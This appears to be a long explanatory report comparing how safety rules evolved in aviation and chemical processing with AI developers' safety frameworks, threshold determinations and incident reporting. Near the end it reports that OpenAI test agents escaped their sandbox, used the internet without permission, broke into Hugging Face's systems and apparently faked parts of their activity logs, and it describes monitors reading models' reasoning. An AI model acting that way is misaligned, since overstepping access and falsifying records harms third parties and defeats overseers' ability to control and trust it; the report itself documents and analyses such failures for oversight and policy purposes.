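| Comets, 1954 | Engineers can predict how long a structure will stay free of cracks | Fail-safe design (late 1950s): the structure must hold with an obvious crack or a broken part until someone finds it |
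| F-111 bomber, 1969 | A new airframe has no serious flaws | Damage-tolerance rules of the US Air Force (1974–75): designers must assume flaws from the start and show that they grow slowly enough |
| Dan-Air Boeing 707, 1977 | Inspectors will find the damage in time | Extra inspections for older aircraft |
| Aloha Airlines Boeing 737, 1988 | Small cracks stay separate | Programs for aging aircraft and, in 2011, a limit on each type's life based on full-scale tests |

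The F-111 lost a wing after only 107 flight hours because the factory had missed a flaw almost an inch long. The Dan-Air freighter lost half its tailplane. Boeing had designed that part to be fail-safe, but inspectors could not see the damage until a main member had broken completely, and the remaining structure then failed before anyone could inspect it. Boeing had also changed much of the tailplane's top skin from aluminum to stainless steel. The rules did not require a new full-scale fatigue test after the change, and Boeing did not run one. A later test reproduced the failure.

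The 2011 limit in effect brought back the fixed life that fail-safe design had replaced. The rules took 57 years to reach their present form, and parts of them reversed earlier ones. This doesn't mean the early rules were useless, but fatigue was not a solved problem in 1960 or 1975.

### The 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and these engines tended to push the nose up in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a single sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved the stabilizer, the horizontal part of the tail, to bring the nose down, so one faulty sensor could set it off.

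Pilots already had a procedure for a "runaway" stabilizer, one that moves when it should not. It required them to hold the control column firmly, disconnect the autopilot, cut power to the stabilizer's motor with two switches, and adjust the stabilizer by hand. Boeing assumed a crew would recognize an MCAS failure as a runaway and follow this procedure. It therefore left out specific training on MCAS, according to FLYING magazine. Boeing also had a commercial reason to keep training short. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* identifies "Level B" training, which needs no simulator, as a design objective for the airplane.

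*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), examined Boeing's reasoning. Boeing had tested pilots in a simulator by moving the stabilizer as MCAS would, but had not simulated the broken sensor that could cause the movement. In flight, the broken sensor also made the control column shake to warn of a stall, and set off alerts that the two sides' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. Pilots in the air therefore faced several apparent emergencies at once, rather than only the runaway stabilizer seen in the simulator.

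The movement was also easy to misread. Boeing expected pilots to recognize a continuous push as a runaway, but MCAS pushed for about ten seconds and then stopped. If a pilot used the trim switches, it stopped sooner and started again five seconds after the pilot released them.

One crew did work out the problem, on a Lion Air flight in October 2018. After several pushes, the captain noticed that the stabilizer was moving by itself. He cut its power, turned it back on, saw the problem return, and cut it again, and the airplane landed safely. On its next flight, a different crew countered more than 20 pushes in six minutes before the airplane crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people.

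The FAA responded by expanding the existing procedure to describe the signs of a bad sensor and tell pilots to leave the switches off for the rest of the flight. Four months later, in March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines crew discussed the switches and apparently used them. But the airplane was already badly out of trim, and the pilots had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. Shortly before the crash, the power seems to have come back on. MCAS pushed the nose down again, and 157 people died.

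The missing cue explains only part of what happened. The Ethiopian crew seems to have found the right procedure and still could not save the airplane, so it was also in doubt whether the second condition, a response that works, had been met. Boeing rewrote both the software and the procedure. The NTSB was more worried about the assumptions, which Boeing used on all its models and FAA guidance allowed. In 2002, a joint FAA and industry study had warned that methods for predicting pilots' errors were poor.

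### Texas City

The explosion at BP's Texas City refinery involved no new technology. Trevor Kletz had argued in a 1993 book, *Lessons from Disaster*, that organizations have no memory. People remember an accident, but they change jobs or retire, and their successors inherit a precaution without knowing what it is for. Sooner or later someone drops it to save time or money. Kletz recommended including in each rule the reason for it and the accident that led to it.

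On March 23, 2005, workers were restarting a tower that separates liquid hydrocarbons. They pumped liquid in for more than three hours without letting any out, while a faulty gauge showed the level falling. The 170-foot tower overfilled, relief valves opened, and liquid shot out of a tall vent stack. The vapor exploded, killing 15 people in or near trailers that BP had parked as close as 121 feet away, and injuring 180 others.

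Engineers had long known a safer design, which sends such releases to a flare that burns them. CSB's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) lists the chances to install one:

- In 1992 OSHA cited a similar stack as unsafe, but withdrew the citation after Amoco, the refinery's owner at the time, argued that the stack met industry standards.
- In 1997 Amoco replaced the stack with much the same thing, although its own rules called for a flare or similar equipment whenever it made a major modification.
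- In 2002 BP's engineers proposed a flare, and the company chose something cheaper.

The stack had also released flammable material in eight serious incidents, and the tower had run too full during most startups. Neither company investigated these events. The written startup procedure was out of date and did not address the recurring problems, so operators had come to believe they could alter or ignore it.

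Forgetting is only part of the explanation, since the engineers who proposed a flare in 2002 had plainly not forgotten the hazard. Kletz, quoted in CSB's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion*, says that accidents happen because "we do not use available knowledge." At Texas City, some of this knowledge had faded, and people with other priorities overruled some of what remained. BP ordered budget cuts of 25 percent in 1999 and again in 2005, and the refinery's central training staff shrank from 28 to eight.

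BP's managers also judged safety by the refinery's very low rate of personal injuries. That rate mostly reflects common accidents such as falls and is a poor guide to the chance of an explosion.

A review of the budget and staff cuts might have caught the danger, but OSHA's management-of-change rule covers changes to equipment, not budgets or staffing. The same gap had appeared 31 years earlier at Flixborough, where an engineer's post was vacant. CSB asked OSHA to close the gap, and in March 2025 that request was the only one of its 26 Texas City recommendations still open. The industry did write new standards on trailers, fatigue, safety indicators and flares.

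New standards did not guarantee that people would remember earlier accidents. In September 2022, liquid naphtha overflowed from a vessel at a BP refinery near Toledo, Ohio, and caught fire, killing two workers. CSB found that the refinery had not learned from Texas City or from its own similar overflow in 2019, according to AIHA (2024). Operators had received more than 3,700 alarms in the 12 hours before the fire. In one ten-minute period they received 281, although people can respond to only about ten in that time.

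### Hijackers

Hijacking, unlike cracking in an aircraft's aluminum skin, is an adversarial hazard, meaning that the people who cause it can change their behavior in response to efforts to control it.

From the 1960s until 2001, American airline crews learned to go along with hijackers' demands, land the airplane, and leave the rest to the police or the military. The FAA called this the Common Strategy, and it was based on scores of cases. Most hijackers had wanted asylum, money or the release of prisoners, and longer hijackings were more likely to end peacefully. The guidance seemed to meet all four conditions: the cue was obvious, the response usually worked, there were few variants, and the pattern had held for decades.

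But the American guidance assumed that hijackers wanted to live. A warning came in December 1994, when hijackers seized an Air France jet in Algiers and apparently planned to crash it in Paris. French commandos stormed the plane in Marseille. This was one case against many in which hijackers had wanted to live, and the guidance did not change.

On September 11, 2001, a hijacker on the first airplane told everyone to stay quiet because they were returning to the airport, which made the attack look like a familiar kind of hijacking. The old approach of cooperating with hijackers failed on three airplanes that morning. On the fourth, passengers learned by phone what had happened to the others, and they attacked the hijackers about 70 minutes after the first crash. Everyone aboard died, but the airplane did not reach its target.

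More data would not have helped much. The rule of three works only if the risk stays the same, but attackers choose their flights and methods. A long, successful record even helps them, because they can learn from it what the crew will do.

Regulators then required strong, locked cockpit doors, which keep hijackers away from the controls whatever their motives. That seems better than a rule that relies on guessing motives, but it still depends on the pilots inside being trustworthy. In March 2015 the co-pilot of a Germanwings airliner locked the captain out and flew the plane into a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board.

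### When the rule outlives the hazard

Rules can also keep restricting people after the danger has shrunk. In 1953 American regulators required twin-engine airliners to stay within 60 minutes' flying time, on one engine, of a suitable airport. This was sensible because piston engines failed often. Jet engines were far more reliable, but the limit stayed, so airlines had to fly twin-engine planes on longer routes across the Atlantic or use planes with more engines.

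In 1985 the FAA began to allow twin-engine diversions of up to 120 minutes for airlines and airplanes with a good enough record, and in 1988 it extended the limit to 180. If an engine fails λ times per hour on average, the chance that the remaining engine fails during a diversion of T hours is about λT. The FAA's benchmark for 120 minutes was about 0.05 engine shutdowns per 1,000 hours, which gives a chance of 1 in 10,000. For 180 minutes it was 0.02, which gives about 1 in 17,000. The risk at the benchmark was lower for the longer diversion because the FAA required a lower shutdown rate before allowing the extra time.

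The case for long-range flights on two engines assumes that the engines fail independently. In 1983 mechanics left oil seals off all three engines of an Eastern Air Lines jet, and all three stopped over the sea near Miami. The crew restarted one just in time. Maintenance programs for long-range twin-engine jets therefore discourage airlines from having the same mechanic do the same job on both engines in the same visit. Regulators had replaced a crude limit on these flights with a set of conditions that required much more knowledge.

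Rules like this can survive for years because the harm they do, such as the fuel wasted on an unnecessary detour, is too mundane to prompt an official inquiry.

### Whether other industries can copy aviation

Airliners are now so safe that other industries often treat aviation's rules as a model. The sociologist John Downer (2023), in *Rational Accidents*, argues that this misunderstands where the safety came from. His argument runs roughly as follows:

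1. A test or calculation always differs from real use, and engineers have to judge which differences matter.
2. Those judgments can be reasonable and still wrong, so tests and calculations cannot establish extreme reliability by themselves.
3. Airliners became extremely reliable anyway, because manufacturers changed their designs slowly, airlines flew similar airplanes for vast numbers of hours, and investigators studied the failures.
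4. An industry with few units in service, or with designs that change quickly, can copy the rules but not the experience behind them.

The Comet fits the first two steps well. The 18,000-cycle test differed from real flights in ways that seemed harmless, and the court did not consider the engineers unreasonable. The later fatigue rules fit the third step because each resulted from failures in service. The twin-engine rule also fits the third step, since regulators relaxed it only after they had years of engine data.

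The whole Comet fleet had flown only about 25,000 hours when the second airplane broke up near Naples. The crashes showed that something was wrong, and researchers at Farnborough found the cause within months by testing an airplane to destruction. An industry that can reproduce its failures may not need decades of operating experience for every rule, though it probably does for failures nobody has thought to reproduce.

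The 737 MAX supports Downer's emphasis on stable designs, but it also shows how hard stability is to judge. The MAX was nominally a modest update of an airplane with decades of service. Boeing kept its assumptions about pilots from earlier models, even though MCAS introduced a kind of failure that earlier crews had never faced. Past flights are evidence only about the parts of a design, and of the pilots' job, that stay the same. The comparison between learning time and the time between changes applies here to a single component.

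Texas City shows that a stable design does not ensure safety. The stack's basic design dated from the 1950s, but neither Amoco nor BP investigated the many warnings. Manufacturing can also get worse. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight, after workers had left out the bolts that should have held it. In *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, Downer treats such a simple error as an ominous anomaly. The theory concerns equipment failures, so it does not cover the hijackings.

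Downer seems right that rules alone won't reproduce aviation's safety record. His argument is a weaker case against borrowing any of aviation's rules, because many of them aren't meant to limit failures to one in a billion hours. A confidential reporting system or a checklist can be useful long before anyone can show that an industry is extremely safe.

In 2001, René Amalberti, a French physician who worked on human factors for Europe's aviation regulators, argued that once a transport system is almost totally safe, adding rules brings less and less benefit. The remaining accidents come from unusual combinations of events, so a rule written in response to one accident may do little to prevent the next. Rules also pile up because regulators seldom remove any. Elvik examined the idea using Norwegian railways and asks whether a very safe system reaches a point where there is too little information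 to improve it further. In Norway, years with no passenger deaths in air, rail or sea travel are not uncommon.

The arithmetic supports that worry. If one flight in a million ends in an accident and a new rule cuts that rate by 10 percent, showing the effect would take about 1.5 billion flights without the rule and as many with it, according to the formula used for the anesthesia trials. At 40 million flights a year, that means about 37 years without the rule and another 37 with it. A regulator could adopt dozens of such rules without learning which ones worked.

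Amalberti's claim applies to hazards that don't change. It would have been bad advice about MCAS, which created a new hazard inside a very safe system. But it helps explain why few rules are relaxed as carefully as the twin-engine limit was. Engines shut down often enough for regulators to count the failures and see when the old limit no longer made sense. Nobody can do the same for a rule against an accident that happens once in 30 years, and few officials would want to remove such a rule to test whether it is still needed.

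## What AI developers' safety frameworks codify, and how they have been revised

AI developers started writing safety rules in advance, whereas aviation, chemical processing and anesthesia got most of theirs after people had died. Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, describes its framework as a way to handle risks that are absent when it writes the policy but could emerge quickly. When it published the first version in September 2023, language models were essentially chat programs. By early 2026 they could also browse the web, run code and carry out multi-step tasks on their own.

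The original idea behind Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, was to tie stricter safeguards to capability thresholds through if-then commitments. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

### The parts of a framework

A framework has six main parts. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) shows how they fit together in its treatment of known chemical and biological weapons.

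1. The threat model describes how the harm would come about. Here, someone with roughly an undergraduate science degree uses an AI model to make and release a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage.
2. A model reaches the capability threshold when it can significantly help such a person.
3. Model evaluations are tests of whether a model has reached the threshold. In September 2026 Anthropic judged that its Mythos 5.1 model had.
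4. The safeguards include classifiers, which are programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers. Anthropic also pays outsiders to look for ways around the classifiers, and protects the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, from theft.
5. The decision-makers are Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of the directors. Those two bodies must also approve if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose.
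6. Review takes the form of a risk report every three to six months. Outside experts have to review it in some circumstances, and another outside firm checks about once a year whether Anthropic followed its own procedures.

The threshold works like Rasmussen's cue, since people use it to recognize which rule applies. Some thresholds are quite detailed, such as the one for novel weapons. A model reaches it when a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs can use the model in place of scarce experts, of whom there might be a few hundred in the world. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 fell short of this threshold, though "with some uncertainty."

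All three of Hale and Swuste's types of rule appear in version 3.4.

| Type of rule | Examples |
|---|---|
| Goal | Individual users and small teams should not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm |
| Process | Make a strong argument that the goal is met; explain whether the benefits of a model justify its risks |
| Action | Publish a risk report every three to six months; give the complete version to at least 200 employees; send it to outside reviewers within a week of sending it to the board |

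The most precise action rules concern paperwork rather than the models. An outsider can easily check whether a report came out on time, but not whether its argument is sound. OSHA inspectors have the same difficulty judging hazard analyses.

At least one goal is easier to check. Anthropic set out to find more ways around its biological-weapons classifiers than all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company built an automated system, compared it with bounties run from April to September 2026, and reached the goal in October, almost three months early. Anthropic ran the comparison itself, but it had defined success in advance.

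### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the law

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework sets two capability levels, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model with High capability, and during development if the capability is Critical. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and OpenAI's leadership decides.

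Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework sets "critical capability levels" for much the same dangers that OpenAI's covers, and also for AI that manipulates people on a large scale. The company runs "early warning" evaluations, which are meant to detect when a model is approaching a critical level, and it reviews a safety case before releasing a model that has reached one.

All three companies mostly state goals for their safeguards and use process rules to decide whether a model meets them. All three also qualify their commitments to account for competitors. OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind noted that its measures would protect society only if other developers took similar ones.

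Governments have begun to require written safety frameworks. California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a framework, follow it, review it every year and explain any major change. Developers must describe their thresholds and safeguards but can choose what they are. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also requires large developers to have a written safety framework. The European Union's Code of Practice, which companies can sign voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, is somewhat stricter about thresholds. Companies that sign it must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that their model has not reached.

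These rules govern how companies write their own rules, much like OSHA's requirement that chemical companies write their own operating procedures. California's legislators were more specific about the harm, defining a catastrophic risk in SB 53 as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Anthropic uses the term in its ordinary sense in its Responsible Scaling Policy and addresses legal requirements in a separate document, so it can revise the policy without necessarily changing what it has promised regulators.

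### Nine versions in three years

Anthropic has kept a public record of its changes, which makes its policy the easiest of the three to follow.

| Version | What became looser or more general | What became stricter or more exact |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Tests chosen in advance, numerical rules for testing, detailed lists of safeguards | New threshold for AI that speeds up AI research |
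| 2.1, March 2025 | Promise to define tests for the next safety level in advance | New threshold for help to state weapons programs; research threshold split in two |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Protection against theft by sophisticated insiders | Nothing |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Lists of future safeguards; promise to keep risks acceptable whatever competitors do | Regular risk reports; public list of safety goals |
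| 3.1, April 2026 | Nothing | Meaning of "doubling" the pace of AI progress |
| 3.2, April 2026 | Nothing | Trust may request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers |
| 3.3, May 2026 | Nothing clearly looser | Threshold for novel weapons revised to fit the threat better |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Fewer employees must receive the complete risk report | Research threshold again; Anthropic must disclose that it has removed material from public reports |

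The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy grouped models and safeguards into AI Safety Levels. Anthropic defined levels 2 and 3 in detail and left level 4 and above mostly blank, hoping to fill them in once it knew more.

Anthropic's framework also set exact rules for testing, several of which used "effective compute," the computing power that goes into a model, adjusted for better algorithms. If a developer uses three times as much computing power and its algorithms become three times as efficient, effective compute grows ninefold. Anthropic was supposed to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, or every three months. Testers had to use 1 percent of compute to draw out a model's full abilities, and leave a sixfold buffer so that a model would fail a test well before it became dangerous.

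A year later Anthropic (2026) listed four ways in which it had fallen short:

- It finished one round of tests three days late.
- It changed the tasks in a test of autonomy without changing the policy that named them.
- Some tests left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model.
- In one domain, nobody had designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer.

Anthropic concluded that none of these lapses had created more than minimal risk. It began tracking the missing techniques and dealt with the other three lapses partly by rewriting the rules. The original rules were exact enough for anyone with the records to see that the company had broken them, but most of the replacements seem less exact.

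Some of the numbers did require knowledge that nobody had. Setting a buffer requires knowing how fast dangerous abilities grow with effective compute, and knowing the size of an effect ranks fairly high on Bohn's scale. Anthropic said that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to predict how large the buffer should be. It also found that testing every three months pushed its teams to test often rather than thoroughly, so it changed the interval to six months.

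In version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic also stopped choosing its tests in advance. Such tests might miss new risks or raise the alarm too early, and its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. Instead, the company would make a positive case that a model was far enough from the threshold. This is close to a safety case, and Anthropic said in *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* that it was drawing on risk management in other high-consequence industries.

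The first version of Anthropic's framework required stronger safeguards for models that could copy themselves and keep themselves running. Anthropic later explained that it had wanted some threshold in force while it worked out what the threats were, and that models at the level it first chose did not need such strong safeguards. It turned the threshold into a checkpoint that leads to more testing.

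Version 2.2 made a narrower change, no longer requiring Anthropic's level 3 safeguards to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Anthropic reasoned that the main biological threat came from large numbers of people getting access to an unguarded model, and that they were more likely to do so by tricking the classifiers than by theft. It also argued that few employees would be able to steal a model. The argument is plausible, but Anthropic reduced the requirement in the same month that it first put the safeguards into use.

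### Why Anthropic rewrote the policy

Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy, including *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards would keep the risks acceptable. Version 3.0 divided that commitment into a list of measures Anthropic plans to take whatever other companies do, and a more ambitious list that it recommends to the whole industry but does not promise to follow alone.

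The company gave several reasons, the first being that the thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models had clearly come close to some of them, but it often could not tell whether they had crossed them. When in doubt, it applied the stricter safeguards, but it could hardly persuade governments or competitors to act on evidence that had left its own staff unsure.

Biology was its main example. By early 2026 Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low. But passing these tests does not show that a model would help someone make a biological weapon in a laboratory. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out, and the results were ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

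The second reason was competition. Anthropic argued that if one developer stopped to build safeguards while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace of development, and the one that stopped would lose its influence and its ability to do safety research. The company acknowledged that this had not happened yet. It also has a commercial interest in not stopping, which is a reason to want someone else to check the argument.

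Some of the stronger safeguards may also be impossible for one company to implement alone. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, a research organization, which described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies. Governments had acted more slowly than Anthropic had hoped, as politicians turned their attention to competitiveness and growth. The company could have defined the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

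Anthropic thought the old policy had partly worked. It said the policy had pushed its staff to build better classifiers, and that the company had been able to put the level 3 safeguards, which the first version had described in detail, in place at reasonable cost.

The new policy does still require Anthropic to delay its own work in two situations, both of which involve a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research:

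- Anthropic has such a model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It must then delay as long as it needs to make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, unless it loses its lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make strong arguments of this kind. It must then delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs.

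Neither applies in a close race with at least one careless competitor. Anthropic can still pause in other circumstances, as version 3.1 made explicit.

Anthropic found its lists of controls "overly rigid," so for future models it requires a strong argument instead. The argument has to show, for example, that using or stealing a model will not make people significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic admits that one company's idea of a good argument may be very different from another's. It thinks the best solution would be for outside bodies to decide which arguments are good enough, as British regulators already do with chemical plants' safety reports.

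Anthropic has mostly made its policy on tests and safeguards more general, removing many of the numbers it began with. Steamboat law became more specific, moving from inspections without criteria in 1838 to a pressure test in 1852. Anthropic hopes that its recommendations will become "increasingly specific over time," but version 3.4 of the policy does not set a date for this or identify what evidence would make it possible. Whether these revisions are progress or retreat is disputed.

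### The threshold for automated research

Anthropic has four times redefined its threshold for AI that can do AI research, mostly to make it more exact. The company treats this capability as especially important because faster research could bring all the other dangers sooner.

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy introduced a capability threshold for systems that could significantly advance AI development. Version 2.1 divided the threshold into two levels: AI that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, and AI that could dramatically speed up progress. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic said that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not reached the first level, but that this was getting harder to rule out and required more subjective judgments than it would like. To avoid depending on those judgments alone, Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by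 the model.

Two weeks later, version 3.0 changed the test to whether AI could compress two years of progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic had not adequately supported its argument that the risk from automated research was very low at that time.

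Readers then pointed out that "doubling" could mean doubling the pace of progress or the productivity of researchers. In version 3.1 Anthropic explained that it meant the pace, which is much harder to double. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) shows why with a simple model. Better algorithms come from researchers' labor, L, and computing power for experiments, C. If the two matter equally, the pace of improvement is proportional to √(L × C). To make algorithms improve two to three times as fast with the same computing power, labor has to become four to nine times as productive. Cotra estimated that doubling overall progress would take about this much, because progress also depends on a growing supply of computing power for training, which AI does not speed up. In informal polls in October 2026, Anthropic's staff said their best internal model made them about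 12 times as fast. If the threshold had meant productivity, the company would probably have met it much earlier.

Under version 3.4, Anthropic meets the threshold in either of two ways. One is a model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress, which has three parts:

1. Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the rate it would expect without much help from AI, and also at twice the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without such help.
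2. It is plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more computing power.
3. If the trend continues, even faster progress seems likely.

Doubling the rate of progress means doubling the exponent, so if effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, twice the rate is 9², or 81-fold, in a year. The two comparisons in the first part matter when progress would otherwise be slowing down. Suppose growth would have dropped to threefold a year without AI, and AI brings it back up to ninefold. Progress is then twice as fast as it would have been, since 3² = 9, but no faster than before, so the threshold is not met. Anthropic added this clarification in July 2026 and admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize."

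Even with this definition, people disagreed about whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that the research abilities of its Mythos 5 model were on the expected trend. In the public version of its August risk report, the company said AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. In that version, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it called a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

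METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by July 15. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and Anthropic, leaned toward thinking it had not.

METR also examined Anthropic's progress up to October, using internal data and interviews. In its main analysis, Anthropic's scores on a combined index of many benchmarks had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other assumptions about how difficulty varies between tasks, most of which fitted the data about equally well, gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR thought AI was responsible for roughly 80 percent of the increase by October, though it called this estimate subjective.

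A threshold of two falls in the middle of that range, so the benchmark data alone cannot show whether Anthropic has crossed it. METR had other evidence, but readers cannot check most of it. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers speed up. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the private material, concluded from the published report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

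### What the November determination rested on

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and it disclosed its view in successive drafts of its prospectus, which Zinner (2026) compared in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. On October 26 the company warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On November 2 it added that this had happened before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10 it said it had met the threshold.

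The determination rested on Anthropic's expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had said that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. METR (2026) also thought it unlikely that this model could fully automate AI research. The determination is compatible with Anthropic's earlier statement because the second way of meeting the threshold depends on the pace of progress across models rather than on any single model.

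A company has good reason to consider forecasts when deciding whether to apply safeguards, because benchmark scores show faster progress only after the research behind it is done. A company that waited for the scores would always apply its safeguards late. But a forecast is harder for outsiders to check than a test. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when, and Anthropic's forecasts were among the evidence that METR could not publish.

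It is also unclear what the determination requires. Anthropic's plan for this threshold includes ambitious research on security, complete logs of its important AI development, which AI would search for suspicious behavior by staff or models, and systematic tests of whether its models have dangerous goals. The plan does not require Anthropic to stop. The policy requires outside review when a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out important information. A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the research threshold, but the company has met that threshold without naming a model that crosses it, so the review requirement, read literally, might not apply.

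Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications. Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as its current policy on December 2, 2026. In October, the company also announced plans for a policy framework on the pace of AI development, due by January 15, 2027, because policies that only stop the release of dangerous models might not be enough (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026)).

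### OpenAI's Astra

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattacks if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity level in many well-protected, important real-world systems without human help. It also reaches the threshold if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general aim.

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had reached that conclusion the night before, based on a few days of internal tests and expert opinion. Its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had reached only the High level. Buntz (2026) reports in *Anthropic doubles a science benchmark score with Fable 5.1* that by September 1 OpenAI was saying Astra did cross the Critical threshold.

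OpenAI did not wait for the firmer judgment before acting. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and set up monitoring of everything Astra did as an agent, including during training and evaluation. The monitors read the model's written reasoning and can call in security staff to interrupt it. (Astra was not involved in the July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by other OpenAI agents.)

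Words like "many" and "well-protected" leave room for judgment here too. But hacking is much easier to test than weapons-making or the pace of research. Testers can have a model attack a copy of a real system and see within hours or days whether it breaks in, without endangering anyone. They can repeat the test on the next model, so the evidence can stay current.

OpenAI's response also shows that developers do not always apply their thresholds as written. The framework's threshold is based on what a model can do, but OpenAI acted once it could no longer rule out that Astra had reached it. OpenAI had taken similar steps in June 2025, when its models were approaching the High level in biology, and Anthropic has also applied stricter safeguards when its tests were unclear. A threshold that is hard to measure can still be useful if doubt is enough to trigger the safeguards. However, a company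 may then spend money and time on safeguards that a model turns out not to need, and neither company's framework specifies how much doubt is enough.

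## How AI incidents are reported and turned into rules

Capability thresholds deal mostly with harms that have not happened yet, but AI developers can also learn from things that have gone wrong, as older industries did. This requires people to notice an event, report it, investigate it, share the findings, write a requirement and later check whether it helped. Aviation has public bodies for most of these steps, while in AI, as of late 2026, the developer controls nearly all of them.

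In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their isolated environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI and others have published enough to trace the aftermath from the first warning to a lawsuit.

### The first warnings

In late May, a team at OpenAI saw agents using the internet without permission, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In early July, the agents caused an outage. The security team made repairs and testing resumed, but the leaders handling the outage did not understand what the agents had been doing. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on July 16. OpenAI's own alert came on July 19, and the company disclosed its role on July 21.

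OpenAI had a warning sign almost eight weeks before the alert, but it did not reach anyone who both understood it and could stop the tests. OpenAI also had automated monitors that read models' written reasoning, but was not running them on these tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated the model (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

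### What developers have to report

California's SB 53 has required developers of the largest models to report "critical safety incidents" since January 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines four kinds:

- someone gets at a model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, results in actual harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
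- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, outside a test meant to elicit that behavior.

Only the fourth category can apply when no harm has occurred. The second can apply when nobody is hurt, but only if the damage exceeds $1 billion. Legislators narrowed some of the categories to incidents that actually result in harm, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The law therefore leaves out most near misses, which NASA's aviation reporting system was set up to collect.

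At a hearing on August 10, a state emergency official said that the OpenAI incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The law seems to exclude only tests meant to elicit deception, and OpenAI was testing hacking ability, though KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the exclusion covers the kind of test OpenAI was running. Sixteen days after the hearing, outside investigators reported that some agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which might fit the fourth category if it also showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

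New York and the European Union have their own reporting rules.

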